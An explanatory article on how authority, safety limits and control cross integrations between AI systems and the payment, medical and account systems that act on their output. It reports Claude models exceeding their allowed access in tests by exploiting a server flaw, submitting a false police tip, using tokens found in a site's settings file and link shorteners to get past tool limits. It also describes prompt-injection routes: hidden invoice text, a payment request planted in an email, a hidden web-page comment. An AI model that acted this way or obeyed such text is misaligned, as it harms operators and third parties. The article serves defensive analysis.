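# Delegation of authority from AI systems to external systems: how authority, safety limits and control cross an integration

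## An AI system that informs and an external system that acts

Many AI systems only supply information. A language model might summarize a document or draft a refund request from a customer's complaint. A separate system takes any action that follows, such as payment software that moves the money or a hospital pump that changes the dose. That system acts with its own permissions, which its operators often chose before anyone connected an AI system to it. Delegation of authority from an AI system to an external system happens, or seems to happen, at this handover, when output that carried no permission of its own causes an action that needed one.

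The *supplying system* is the AI system whose output another system uses. The *external system* is the separate system that receives this output and can act on it. The *integration* is the connection that passes one system's output to the other as input, together with the credentials and settings it requires.

Without an integration, a person has to act on the model's output. Granados (2026), in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes the user as the model's hands. The model lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, sends the email and updates the customer database. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, makes a similar distinction. Generative AI produces text, images and other content for people to use, while agentic AI connects a model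 to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in.

The distinction between systems that inform and systems that act is useful, but it can mislead readers about where the acting happens. Even in an agent, the language model itself only produces output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) uses the word "harness" for the software around the model that turns its outputs into actions and feeds the results back in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) gives the same account in more detail: the model receives a list of available tools and outputs a structured request to use one of them, and a host program carries the request out. In that paper's words, "the model proposes", and the rest of the system still has to decide whether the proposal may go ahead. So a product that looks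 like a single agent contains a handover from the model to other software, and the choice of an action, the credential for it and the request behind it may all belong to different parties.

### The invoice example

A hypothetical company buys from 2,000 suppliers and uses an AI assistant to read their invoices. For each invoice, the assistant returns the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account to pay and a warning flag that is on if the invoice looks wrong. The assistant holds no payment credential (a key, password or token that a system presents to get access), so it couldn't log in to the company's bank even if somebody told it to.

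A clerk in the accounts department may pay 40 of the 2,000 suppliers, up to €5,000 a payment and 20 payments a day. The payment system runs under a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. The service account may pay any supplier, up to €250,000 a payment and 400 payments a day.

| | AI assistant | Clerk | Payment system's service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers it may pay | 0 | 40 | 2,000 |
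| Largest single payment | none | €5,000 | €250,000 |
| Payments a day | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Most it can pay out in a day | €0 | €100,000 | €100 million |

The service account needs wide limits because it serves every clerk and department and must be able to pay the largest bill of the year. Nobody at the company made a mistake in setting these limits. Still, the account's daily ceiling is a thousand times the clerk's, and the assistant's output feeds into the system that uses the account.

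### From output to action

Suppose a printing firm, one of the clerk's 40 suppliers, sends a bill for €1,800, and the clerk forwards it to the assistant. The assistant first outputs a record with the firm's name, the amount, an account number and no warning. The record may be right or wrong, but no money has moved yet. The integration then copies the record into the payment system's queue, where it may look exactly like the records that people typed in by hand.

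The third step is the decision to act. The clerk might read the record, compare it with the invoice and press a button, or the company might have set a rule that, on its due date, the payment system pays every record that has no warning. The fourth step is the action. The payment system sends an order to the bank, presenting the service account's credential, and the bank transfers the money.

The third step is the easiest to overlook. Under the automatic rule, no person considers the printing firm's bill. Whoever chose the setting, perhaps a year earlier, decided in advance to pay every invoice that arrived without a flag. The assistant's developers may have meant the flag as advice to a clerk, but the rule treats its absence as permission to pay.

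The six agencies describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow and can use the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments, while the logs appear to show a trusted agent doing ordinary work. The agencies class this as a case of the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who was not entitled to have it done.

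The procurement agent had far too much access, so an obvious remedy is to give it less, but the invoice assistant has no payment access to take away. If its output leads to a wrong payment, the cause has to lie in the integration or in how the payment system treats that output.

### Being able, being entitled and being allowed

A *principal* is a person, organization or program whose authority can be represented and checked. The company, the clerk and the service account are all principals. An AI system can be one too if it has an identity that other systems can recognise. Surapani and colleagues include agents in their hierarchy of principals, but require other components to evaluate the agents' proposals before anything happens.

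*Capability* is what a system is technically able to do. *Authority* is the set of actions a principal is entitled to perform or to cause. Either can exist without the other. The payment system can send €200,000 to any supplier on its list, but the clerk is not entitled to make it do so. When the payment system is down, the clerk is still entitled to pay the printing firm but cannot. The definition includes "or to cause" because the clerk never deals with the bank directly and makes every payment through another system. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar term, *privilege*, which is a right granted to an entity and then expressed in policy or rules.

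*Authorization* is the decision about whether one particular action is allowed. NIST's entry for the term lists about a dozen definitions. Some describe a right that an entity holds, and others describe a senior official's approval for a whole system to operate, with its risks accepted. The printing firm's bill involves a narrower sense, the check that a requested action is approved for a specific entity. These senses are easy to confuse. A finance director who signs off the invoice integration has authorized the system to operate but has not looked at any single payment.

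*Authentication* comes before that decision. NIST defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. The payment system could establish with certainty that a record came from the invoice assistant, but this would not show whether anyone entitled to pay the supplier had asked for the payment. Surapani and colleagues likewise note that an agent may lack the authority for a request even when a valid token shows where the request came from.

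### Limits, control and hostile input

A *safety limit* is a restriction meant to prevent harm. For example, developers may train a model to refuse certain requests, programmers may add a software check that blocks a second payment of the same invoice, and engineers may fit a pump with a stop that keeps its flow below a certain rate. A limit in the model, the software or the equipment does not automatically restrict what happens in the others.

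*Control* is the ability to stop, correct or undo what a system does. A case from August 2026 shows why the definition includes undoing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved this method.

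*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though the text's author had no right to instruct the model. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. At the invoice company, a fraudster could add a line of tiny print to an invoice telling the assistant to return a different bank account and leave the warning off. If the assistant complies, it only returns four pieces of information, one or two of them false, and the harm comes later, when the payment system acts on the record.

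### OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

Integrations of this kind often use OAuth, the common standard for granting an application limited access to somebody's data or services. Before OAuth, an application usually asked for the owner's password, which gave it access to everything the password protected. The owner could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also shut out every other application that used it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) illustrates OAuth with a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in to a server trusted by the site and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an *access token*, a credential that grants specific access for a limited time. The printing service presents the token to the photo site and never sees the password.

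A successor, OAuth 2.1, was still a draft in October 2026. In *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) give the example of a client that only needs to read a user's data and so requests a token that cannot change anything. They also stress that OAuth is an authorization protocol and does not by itself authenticate users.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external systems such as databases, file stores and search engines. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the separate connectors that developers had been maintaining for each data source. MCP spread quickly, and in Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, the project's maintainers report close to half a billion monthly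 downloads of their main software kits.

In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the application that the user works with is the host, and it runs a separate client for each server it connects to. A server offers tools, such as a weather lookup or a database query. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the server returns a result, which the client passes back to the model. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The protocol's rules on authorization are also optional. The protocol uses "capabilities" to mean the features that a client or server declares it supports, so a server that declares the "tools" capability tells the client that it offers tools but does not give anyone permission to use them.

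The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for communication among AI services. It warns in particular that when one agent's output becomes another's input, a receiving system that trusts it blindly may mistake content for instructions.

The invoice company could use MCP to carry the assistant's record to the payment system and an OAuth token to give the integration access. It would still have to work out whether the clerk who forwarded the invoice had the authority to pay it, and whether the bank account on the record belongs to the printing firm.

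### Three questions about every integration

The €1,800 payment from the company's account raises three questions. The first is whose authority it used. The clerk who forwarded the invoice was entitled to pay it, but the bank saw only the service account. The second is whether the payment was subject to any limits the developers trained into the assistant, any checks the payment software makes, both or neither. The third is who could have stopped the payment, at which of the four steps, and whether anyone could get the money back afterwards.

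The answers hardly matter for the printing firm's bill, because the clerk and the service account were both entitled to pay it. They matter if the same clerk forwards an invoice for €180,000 from a supplier outside the 40. The assistant reads the invoice correctly and returns no warning, but the service account is entitled to pay it and the clerk is not. Whether the money goes out then depends on how the company has answered those questions or, if nobody asked them, on what its software does by default.

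## Telling the AI system's capabilities from those of the systems connected to it

Someone in accounts at the invoice company might say "the AI can pay invoices now", while the manager who bought the assistant might say "it only gives information". Both descriptions, though natural, lead to mistakes about what the company has to check.

### Two attribution errors

Saying "the AI can pay invoices" credits the model with something the payment system does. The wording matters because people test, approve and trust a component according to what they think it does. A company that believes the assistant pays invoices will test the assistant. The company might run 5,000 old invoices through the assistant, find that it reads nearly all of them correctly, and approve it for payments. Nobody would have checked the service account's €250,000 limit or the rule that pays every unflagged record, because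 neither is part of the assistant.

The approval also goes out of date if somebody replaces the clerk's button with the automatic rule, because that changes the power to pay. Nobody repeats the tests, because the assistant itself hasn't changed. The company will probably repeat them if it swaps in a better model, even though that doesn't change the power to pay.

"It only gives information" is harder to dispute because it is literally true of the assistant, but people wrongly infer from it that a wrong output can do no more harm than a wrong sentence in a document. Suppose the assistant returns the wrong bank account for one invoice in 1,000. A clerk who pays 20 bills a day would see a wrong account about once every ten working weeks and would have a chance to notice it. Under the automatic rule, with the service account making its maximum of 400 payments a day, the company would send two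 wrong payments a week, each of up to €250,000. The assistant is 99.9% accurate in both arrangements, so assessing only its output would not reveal the difference.

### Model, harness and scaffold

The phrase "the AI" causes part of the confusion because it can mean the model alone or the whole product around it. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning and reasoning. The harness carries out the model's outputs and runs a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts and observes the result. It may also contain checkpoints where a person must approve a step. The scaffold is additional software that gives the model particular tools and services. Some scaffolding widens the range of actions the model can take, for example by letting it operate a graphical interface, while a memory module mainly improves its performance.

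An AI system and the systems connected to it can change independently. According to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, how complex a goal an agent can pursue depends on its model and memory. How far it proceeds without asking anyone depends on how somebody configured it, and what it can affect depends on its tools. For instance, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, a browser tool with the Google login, or a code tool with access tokens.

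What an AI system can do usually depends on both the tools within reach and the model's skill in using them. Reid and colleagues point out that a harness and scaffold are not enough for a competent agent, and they credit much of the recent progress to developers who trained models specifically to plan in many steps and use tools.

The invoice assistant is not an agent under Reid and colleagues' definition, because it has no loop. It reads an invoice, returns a record and stops. The payment system is not part of its scaffold either, since the model has no tool for calling it. A company that kept a register of its AI agents could correctly leave the assistant out, and the register would miss an AI system whose output leads to payments.

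### Four questions and a removal test

Because the parties that choose an action, hold the credential and receive the request can all differ, as Surapani and colleagues note, a company needs a way to keep them apart. A simple test takes nothing more than a spreadsheet. For each action, the company records who chooses it, who holds the credential, who executes it and who can stop it, where "who" may be a person or a program. For the printing firm's bill, the table looks like this:

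| Action | Who chooses it | Who holds the credential | Who executes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return a record of the invoice | Clerk, by forwarding it; the assistant chooses the contents | No payment credential needed | AI assistant | Clerk, by not forwarding it |
| Copy the record into the payment queue | Whoever set up the integration | Integration | Integration | Administrator of the integration |
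| Order the payment, with a clerk's approval | Clerk | Payment system's service account | Payment system | Clerk, or an administrator of the payment system |
| Order the payment under the automatic rule | Whoever wrote the rule, with the assistant's flag settling each case | Payment system's service account | Payment system | An administrator of the payment system, if anyone looks before the due date |

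The assistant executes only the first action, but the last row also lists the assistant under "who chooses it" because its flag determines which records the rule pays. Someone who looked only for credentials would miss this, as would someone who read the bank's records, which show the service account.

The second half of the test is to remove one component at a time and ask whether the action is still possible. Without the assistant, the company can still pay the printing firm, because a clerk can type in the record by hand. The capability to pay therefore does not belong to the assistant. Without the service account's credential, no payment goes out through this system, however good the assistant is. Without the integration, the assistant can still read invoices and the payment system can still pay them, but a person has to transfer the information between them. Together, the integration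 and the automatic rule create a path from the text of an invoice to the bank that involves no person.

The removal test checks only whether an action is possible without the AI, not how likely it is. The company could have paid a fraudster before it bought the assistant, but a clerk who never noticed the tiny print on an invoice would not have followed it. Concluding that the AI makes no difference because the action is still possible without it repeats the second error.

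The test can also fail when two routes lead to the same action. Suppose the company also gave the assistant a browser with the company's bank login saved in it. The assistant could still make the payment if the company removed only the integration or only the browser, so each would look harmless when tested alone. The company would have to remove both together, which it could only do if it knew about both.

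### From tools that read to tools that act

The number of routes depends on the tools that people connect, which are changing quickly. Stein found 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, on 19,388 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to AI applications. A language model sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

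Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. About half of published tools only read data and 36% act, so action tools are more common in the servers people install most than among published tools overall.

The figures show the direction of change better than its size. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download records only an installation, after which the server may be called thousands of times or never. The calculation also counts one installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a server only to read files adds to the action share if the server can also write them. The data also leave out connectors that run remotely or come built into a chatbot. Stein therefore warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what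 companies run every day.

Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems. Finance, however, has more tools than expected for its stakes, and the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Medical tools mostly handle less consequential tasks. For example, they can process an image but cannot authorize a prescription. All of these tools are public, and companies may use riskier ones privately.

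The growth of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, matters more for the removal test. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, and 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act. A tool that only sends cryptocurrency fits in one row of the table, and a company can decide in advance who should be able to stop it. A browser tool can do anything a visitor can do on the websites it can reach, and nobody can list all of those actions in the table beforehand.

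### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models that illustrate the problem with open-ended access. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal impact.

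Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a tip. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited steps like logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

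The model chose to submit the tip. It needed no credential, because anyone may send a tip, and the police website carried out the submission. Only the police department's safeguards stopped the tip in time, by marking it as spam and keeping it from the Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it on July 18.

Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. The model tried a local government's property map, but its ability to click through web pages was restricted. It found access tokens in the site's settings file, which the site sends to visitors' browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. A list of the credentials Anthropic had given the model would not have included these tokens.

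These cases support Stein's claim that a model's tendency to misbehave leads to harmful action only if the model has tools to act with. They also show the claim's limits, because the model's skill also matters. Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server, but it first had to read a script's code and spot the flaw in it. A less skilled model with the same internet access might well have hit the original error and stopped.

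The removal test has a clearer result for some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Without that connection, the same models with the same instructions could not have reached those organizations. But an assessor who relied on the test's description would have recorded the outside systems as unreachable.

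After the October findings, Anthropic deliberately removed that component and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The company also tested new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools blocked every one. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would block behaviour nobody has seen before.

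### Where assessors draw the line

An assessor can't follow every output everywhere it goes, so official bodies limit which systems they examine. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes a project on how AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. The project would cover systems that take instructions, gather further context from other resources, process it and potentially act. It would exclude systems that use only a language model and its training data, as well as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to a model to answer from.

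Agents that only inform can fall inside this boundary. The possible use cases include agents that generate recommendations for decisions and security agents that recommend a response for others to carry out. Such agents need access to several data sources, so there is an identity to check and a permission to manage even if they never change anything. The invoice assistant would probably fall outside because it receives one document at a time and holds no payment credential. That is reasonable for a project about agents' access, but systems outside its scope may still cause harm.

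The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draws its line around the person who receives the output. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
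3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

Under the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and that the software alert the professional when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. FDA also considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the 2026 version of the guidance removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion. FDA now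 weighs time pressure under the fourth criterion, together with the level of automation.

There are good reasons for drawing lines like these. If a regulator had to examine every reference tool and reminder as closely as a pump, it would have little time for pumps. A trained person who can see the reasons for a recommendation is a real safeguard, and the exemption encourages developers to show those reasons. Developers can also say whom their output is for, even though they cannot predict every use of it.

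The objection is that an integration can replace that person with a machine. One of FDA's examples is software that uses a hospital patient's daily blood results to recommend several options for intravenous fluids. It can stay outside the device rules if it also meets the fourth criterion. Suppose a hospital then connects it to an infusion pump that starts the first option. The software still gives the same explanations, but nobody reads them before the fluid flows. FDA reserves the term "health care professional" for individuals with a licence, registration or certification, so the pump does not qualify, and it cannot judge whether a recommendation makes sense for the patient.

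FDA's text addresses part of this objection. Software that its developer intends to drive a pump would fail the third and fourth criteria and so would not qualify for the exemption. But the criteria depend on intended use, and a hospital may build its integration years after the developer wrote the label. Legal responsibility for that change is a separate question.

The objection is more pressing when the software recommends only one option. Under the guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. This is sensible when a doctor reads the output, because adding bad alternatives would not help. But a machine can carry out a single recommendation without any further choice, while a list of several requires somebody to choose one or write a rule for choosing. An assessment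 that relied on a human reader is therefore out of date once the output goes to a machine, even if the software has not changed.

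## How authority passes through an integration without being granted

When a machine replaces a person who reads incoming requests, it often has wider permissions than that person had. People who send it requests can then use it to do things nobody authorized them to do. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models existed. The standard example involves a compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run.

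### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recounts what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The staff wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory, including the statistics file, (SYSX)STAT. Customers could ask the compiler for debugging output and name the file to receive it.

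The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The customer never had permission to write to that file.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but the output code was written before the name SYSX existed, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might want output there. It could reject the name of the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the output code was correct when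 it was written and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the license.

Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose, for each file, between its own authority and the customer's. A request to open the billing file with the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system also had permissions unrelated to files, so Tymshare had to keep extending the fix.

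### Ambient authority and access lists

Before the repair, the compiler could not specify which permission it meant to use. It named a file, and the operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this *ambient authority*, authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself when a worthy person walks up to it. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way, because a program gets its authority from the account it runs under.

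Many systems store permissions in access lists, which record the principals that may use each file or other resource and what they may do. A list can correctly record that the compiler may write to the billing file, but it has no entry for who chose the file. Miller and colleagues trace the error to the separation of the file's name from the permission to use it. One party supplies the name, another supplies the permission, and the deputy combines them. *ACLs don't*, a paper on access control lists, argues that the lists cannot support correct decisions once more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them.

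If the operating system allowed a write only when both the customer and the compiler had permission, the billing file would be protected. But the compiler could no longer record its statistics, because customers don't have permission to write to the statistics file. Giving them that permission would expose the statistics, which, as Hardy points out, also need protection.

### The formal condition

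Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces Hardy's story to four conditions. A privilege here is an operation on a resource, such as writing to the billing file. A confused deputy occurs when there is a requester, a deputy and a privilege such that:

1. the requester does not have the privilege;
2. the deputy has it;
3. the requester sends the deputy a request;
4. the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request.

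The four conditions don't require malice, deception or AI. They all hold if the clerk at the invoice company forwards the €180,000 bill and the payment system pays it, even though the clerk may be honest and the assistant read the bill correctly.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states a similar condition for AI agents. In its example, an employee asks an agent to show everybody's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database for administrative work, so it answers, even though the employee has no such access. This condition is narrower than Gallo's because it covers only requests from authenticated users.

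### The authority to cause an action

Gallo's four conditions are too broad if read literally. The clerk cannot send orders to the bank, so if "privilege" covers only what somebody can do directly, even the printing firm's €1,800 payment involves a confused deputy. So does any purchase where a payment gateway moves money for a shopper.

In the same July 2026 paper, Gallo therefore refines the definition to depend on the authority to *cause* an action. This separates three cases. When the compiler writes its own statistics, it acts for itself, and the customer's permissions are irrelevant. When a payment gateway moves money for a shopper who was entitled to make the payment, the delegation is legitimate, even though the shopper has no access to the banking system. When the compiler writes to a file that the customer chose but was not entitled to change, it is a confused deputy. At the invoice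 company, the €1,800 and €180,000 payments use the same service account and the same kind of bank order, but they differ in what the clerk was entitled to cause.

A check on the service account alone cannot distinguish between users with different authority. Suppose the finance director may approve the €180,000 bill and the clerk may not, and each submits it on a different day. Both times, the payment system presents the same credential for the same payment. A check that reads only the credential and the payment must treat both requests the same way, so it either allows the clerk's or blocks the director's.

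Gallo proves a general version of this. No system can combine the following three properties:

- Its authorization decisions depend only on the authority a program holds, whatever caused the request.
- Programs may hold authority of their own alongside the authority that comes with a request.
- No requester can cause an action outside the requester's own authority.

Gallo considers it impractical to give up the second property, because services need their own permissions, and unsafe to give up the third. That leaves giving up the first, so the decision has to take into account where the request came from. One way to carry that information is to use credentials that can only become narrower as programs pass them on.

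The hardest part in practice may be deciding whose action something is. When the payment system pays a bill under the automatic rule, the company could say that the system is acting on the company's own authority, as the compiler did with its statistics, and that the clerk only delivered mail. The €180,000 payment would then be legitimate. Or it could say that the clerk's forwarding caused the payment, which makes the payment system a confused deputy. Gallo acknowledges that a program under an attacker's influence could pass off a requested action as its own, and leaves telling the two apart to future work. The definition is useful only once the company has decided what forwarding an invoice is supposed to mean.

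### Common routes

The invoice company's integration widens authority through a shared service account, and the software kits for building such integrations do little to prevent this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three kits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools a model can use, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its actual amount and payee, is allowed. A developer using Stripe's kit can restrict the types of action and the key's permissions, but within those limits the public code forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

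In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for replacing a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, and LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. Developers can add the missing check, and Stripe's servers may apply checks that are not in the public code. The audit shows that these kits leave the decision to whoever builds the integration, but it does not show how many builders neglect it.

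An agent may also run on the credentials of the employee who created it. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* covers figures that Nudge Security, a security vendor, released in November 2026. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organizations had agents on at least two. Some platforms give an agent its own account, but often the agent uses its creator's OAuth grant or API key (a password for programs), or a connection that a team shares. Nudge also found at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organizations and at least one OpenAI integration in 67%. Most of these integrations were OAuth grants that an employee made by clicking "allow".

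An agent that a sales manager builds can reach any customer data the manager can. If a junior colleague can send requests to that agent, the colleague may be able to reach the data too. The logs would not show this, because they record everything the agent does under the manager's name. Nudge adds that the agent may keep its access after its creator moves to another job. The figures come from Nudge's own customers, who may not be typical, and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. Nudge says that agents "often" borrow a person's credentials, but its published figures don't include the share that do.

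A recipient can also treat a message as approved because it came from a trusted system. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. They note that the pattern is not specific to AI but consider language models particularly susceptible, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. Ordinary software can make the same mistake, as the invoice company's payment queue does if it handles the assistant's records exactly like those an authorized employee typed in.

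Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical case through several agents. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The coordinating agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but omits the restriction that the user only wanted something read. The finance agent's tool presents a valid credential, and the payment service makes the payment. The service can authenticate the caller but cannot tell that the request began in an email. The attacker never contacts the deputy, unlike Hardy's customer, who typed a file name into a field meant for file names.

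Finally, an agent can create sub-agents to do part of its work. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents that run on a developer's computer: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In these products, sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. A sub-agent therefore has no more authority than its parent, but often much more than its task needs. For example, a sub-agent that only has to read a web page may also be able to delete files, and whoever wrote the page may be able to influence what the sub-agent does, despite having no authority on that computer.

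Li and colleagues also found ambient authority of the kind Hardy described. The agents run under the developer's account, and individual tools perform the access checks, so when the file tool blocks a write to a file, the agent can still write to it through the command line. Approval prompts and sandboxes (restricted environments for running programs) can limit what the whole agent reaches, but they do not create separate levels of permission inside it.

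### The Meta support assistant

Between April and May 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. When Meta launched the assistant in March, the company said it was rigorously testing its AI systems and building in safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

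The assistant helped people who could not get into their accounts, so it had to deal with people who were not logged in, and it could start changes that determined who controlled an account. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the assistant could link a new email address to an existing account and send that address a one-time code for resetting the password.

The attacker opened the recovery process for another person's account and asked the assistant to use a new email address. The system should have compared that address with the one already on the account and refused if they differed. Instead, it skipped the check and sent the attacker the means to reset the password. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

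Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5, attributes the missing comparison to a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". This is plausible if "the tool" means the assistant, which passed on a request as its designers intended, just as Hardy's compiler did what its programmers had written. But Meta disabled the support tool to take the faulty path out of production, so the two were closely connected. Meta also cancelled the outstanding reset links, required the owners of affected accounts to authenticate again, and promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool.

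The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, more than six weeks later. The true number of affected people may be lower. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, Meta counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an attacker, but the rightful owners may have reset some of those passwords themselves.

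The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely. Meta's letter contradicts this, and according to Krebs on Security, the attackers said the method failed on accounts with any two-factor authentication.

The case fits Gallo's definition because the attacker was not entitled to reset somebody else's password, but Meta's system could reset it and did so at the attacker's request. It does not fit the version for authenticated users, since the system never established who was asking. One could reasonably call it an authentication failure instead, and Meta's letter does refer to an "authentication check". The two kinds of failure are hard to separate in account recovery, because the owner is entitled to a reset by being the owner.

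Adding the missing check would also create a problem for people who need account recovery because they have lost access to their old email address. A system that accepts only that address cannot help them, so they need some other proof of ownership, which will usually be slower. An assistant that links any new address on request is more convenient for them, but it also makes it easier for thieves to take over accounts.

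### Whether prompt injection is the right description

Commentators disagreed about whether the attack was a prompt injection. The Decoder described it as one at its core, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish a harmless request from a malicious instruction when both are text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, thought it hardly qualified, because the attackers had simply asked for access and Meta had connected its chatbot to a system that could rush through the whole account recovery process.

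Willison's reading fits the facts better. In a prompt injection, the text's author has no right to instruct the model. Meta built the assistant to take instructions from people who claimed to be locked out, so the attackers were using it as intended, though they had no right to the result. A real owner with a new email address could have typed the same sentence, so even a model that was very good at spotting suspicious wording could not have told the two apart. The Decoder's own remedy, a fixed check outside the model such as a confirmation sent to the original address, also supports this reading.

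A laboratory demonstration by the security firm Quarkslab separates the two problems more clearly. The firm built a medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's history by number. A tester logged in as patient 1 asked for another patient's records and got them without any injection. Quarkslab then instructed the model to access only the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. But when the tester supplied a web page with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's history, the model fetched that history.

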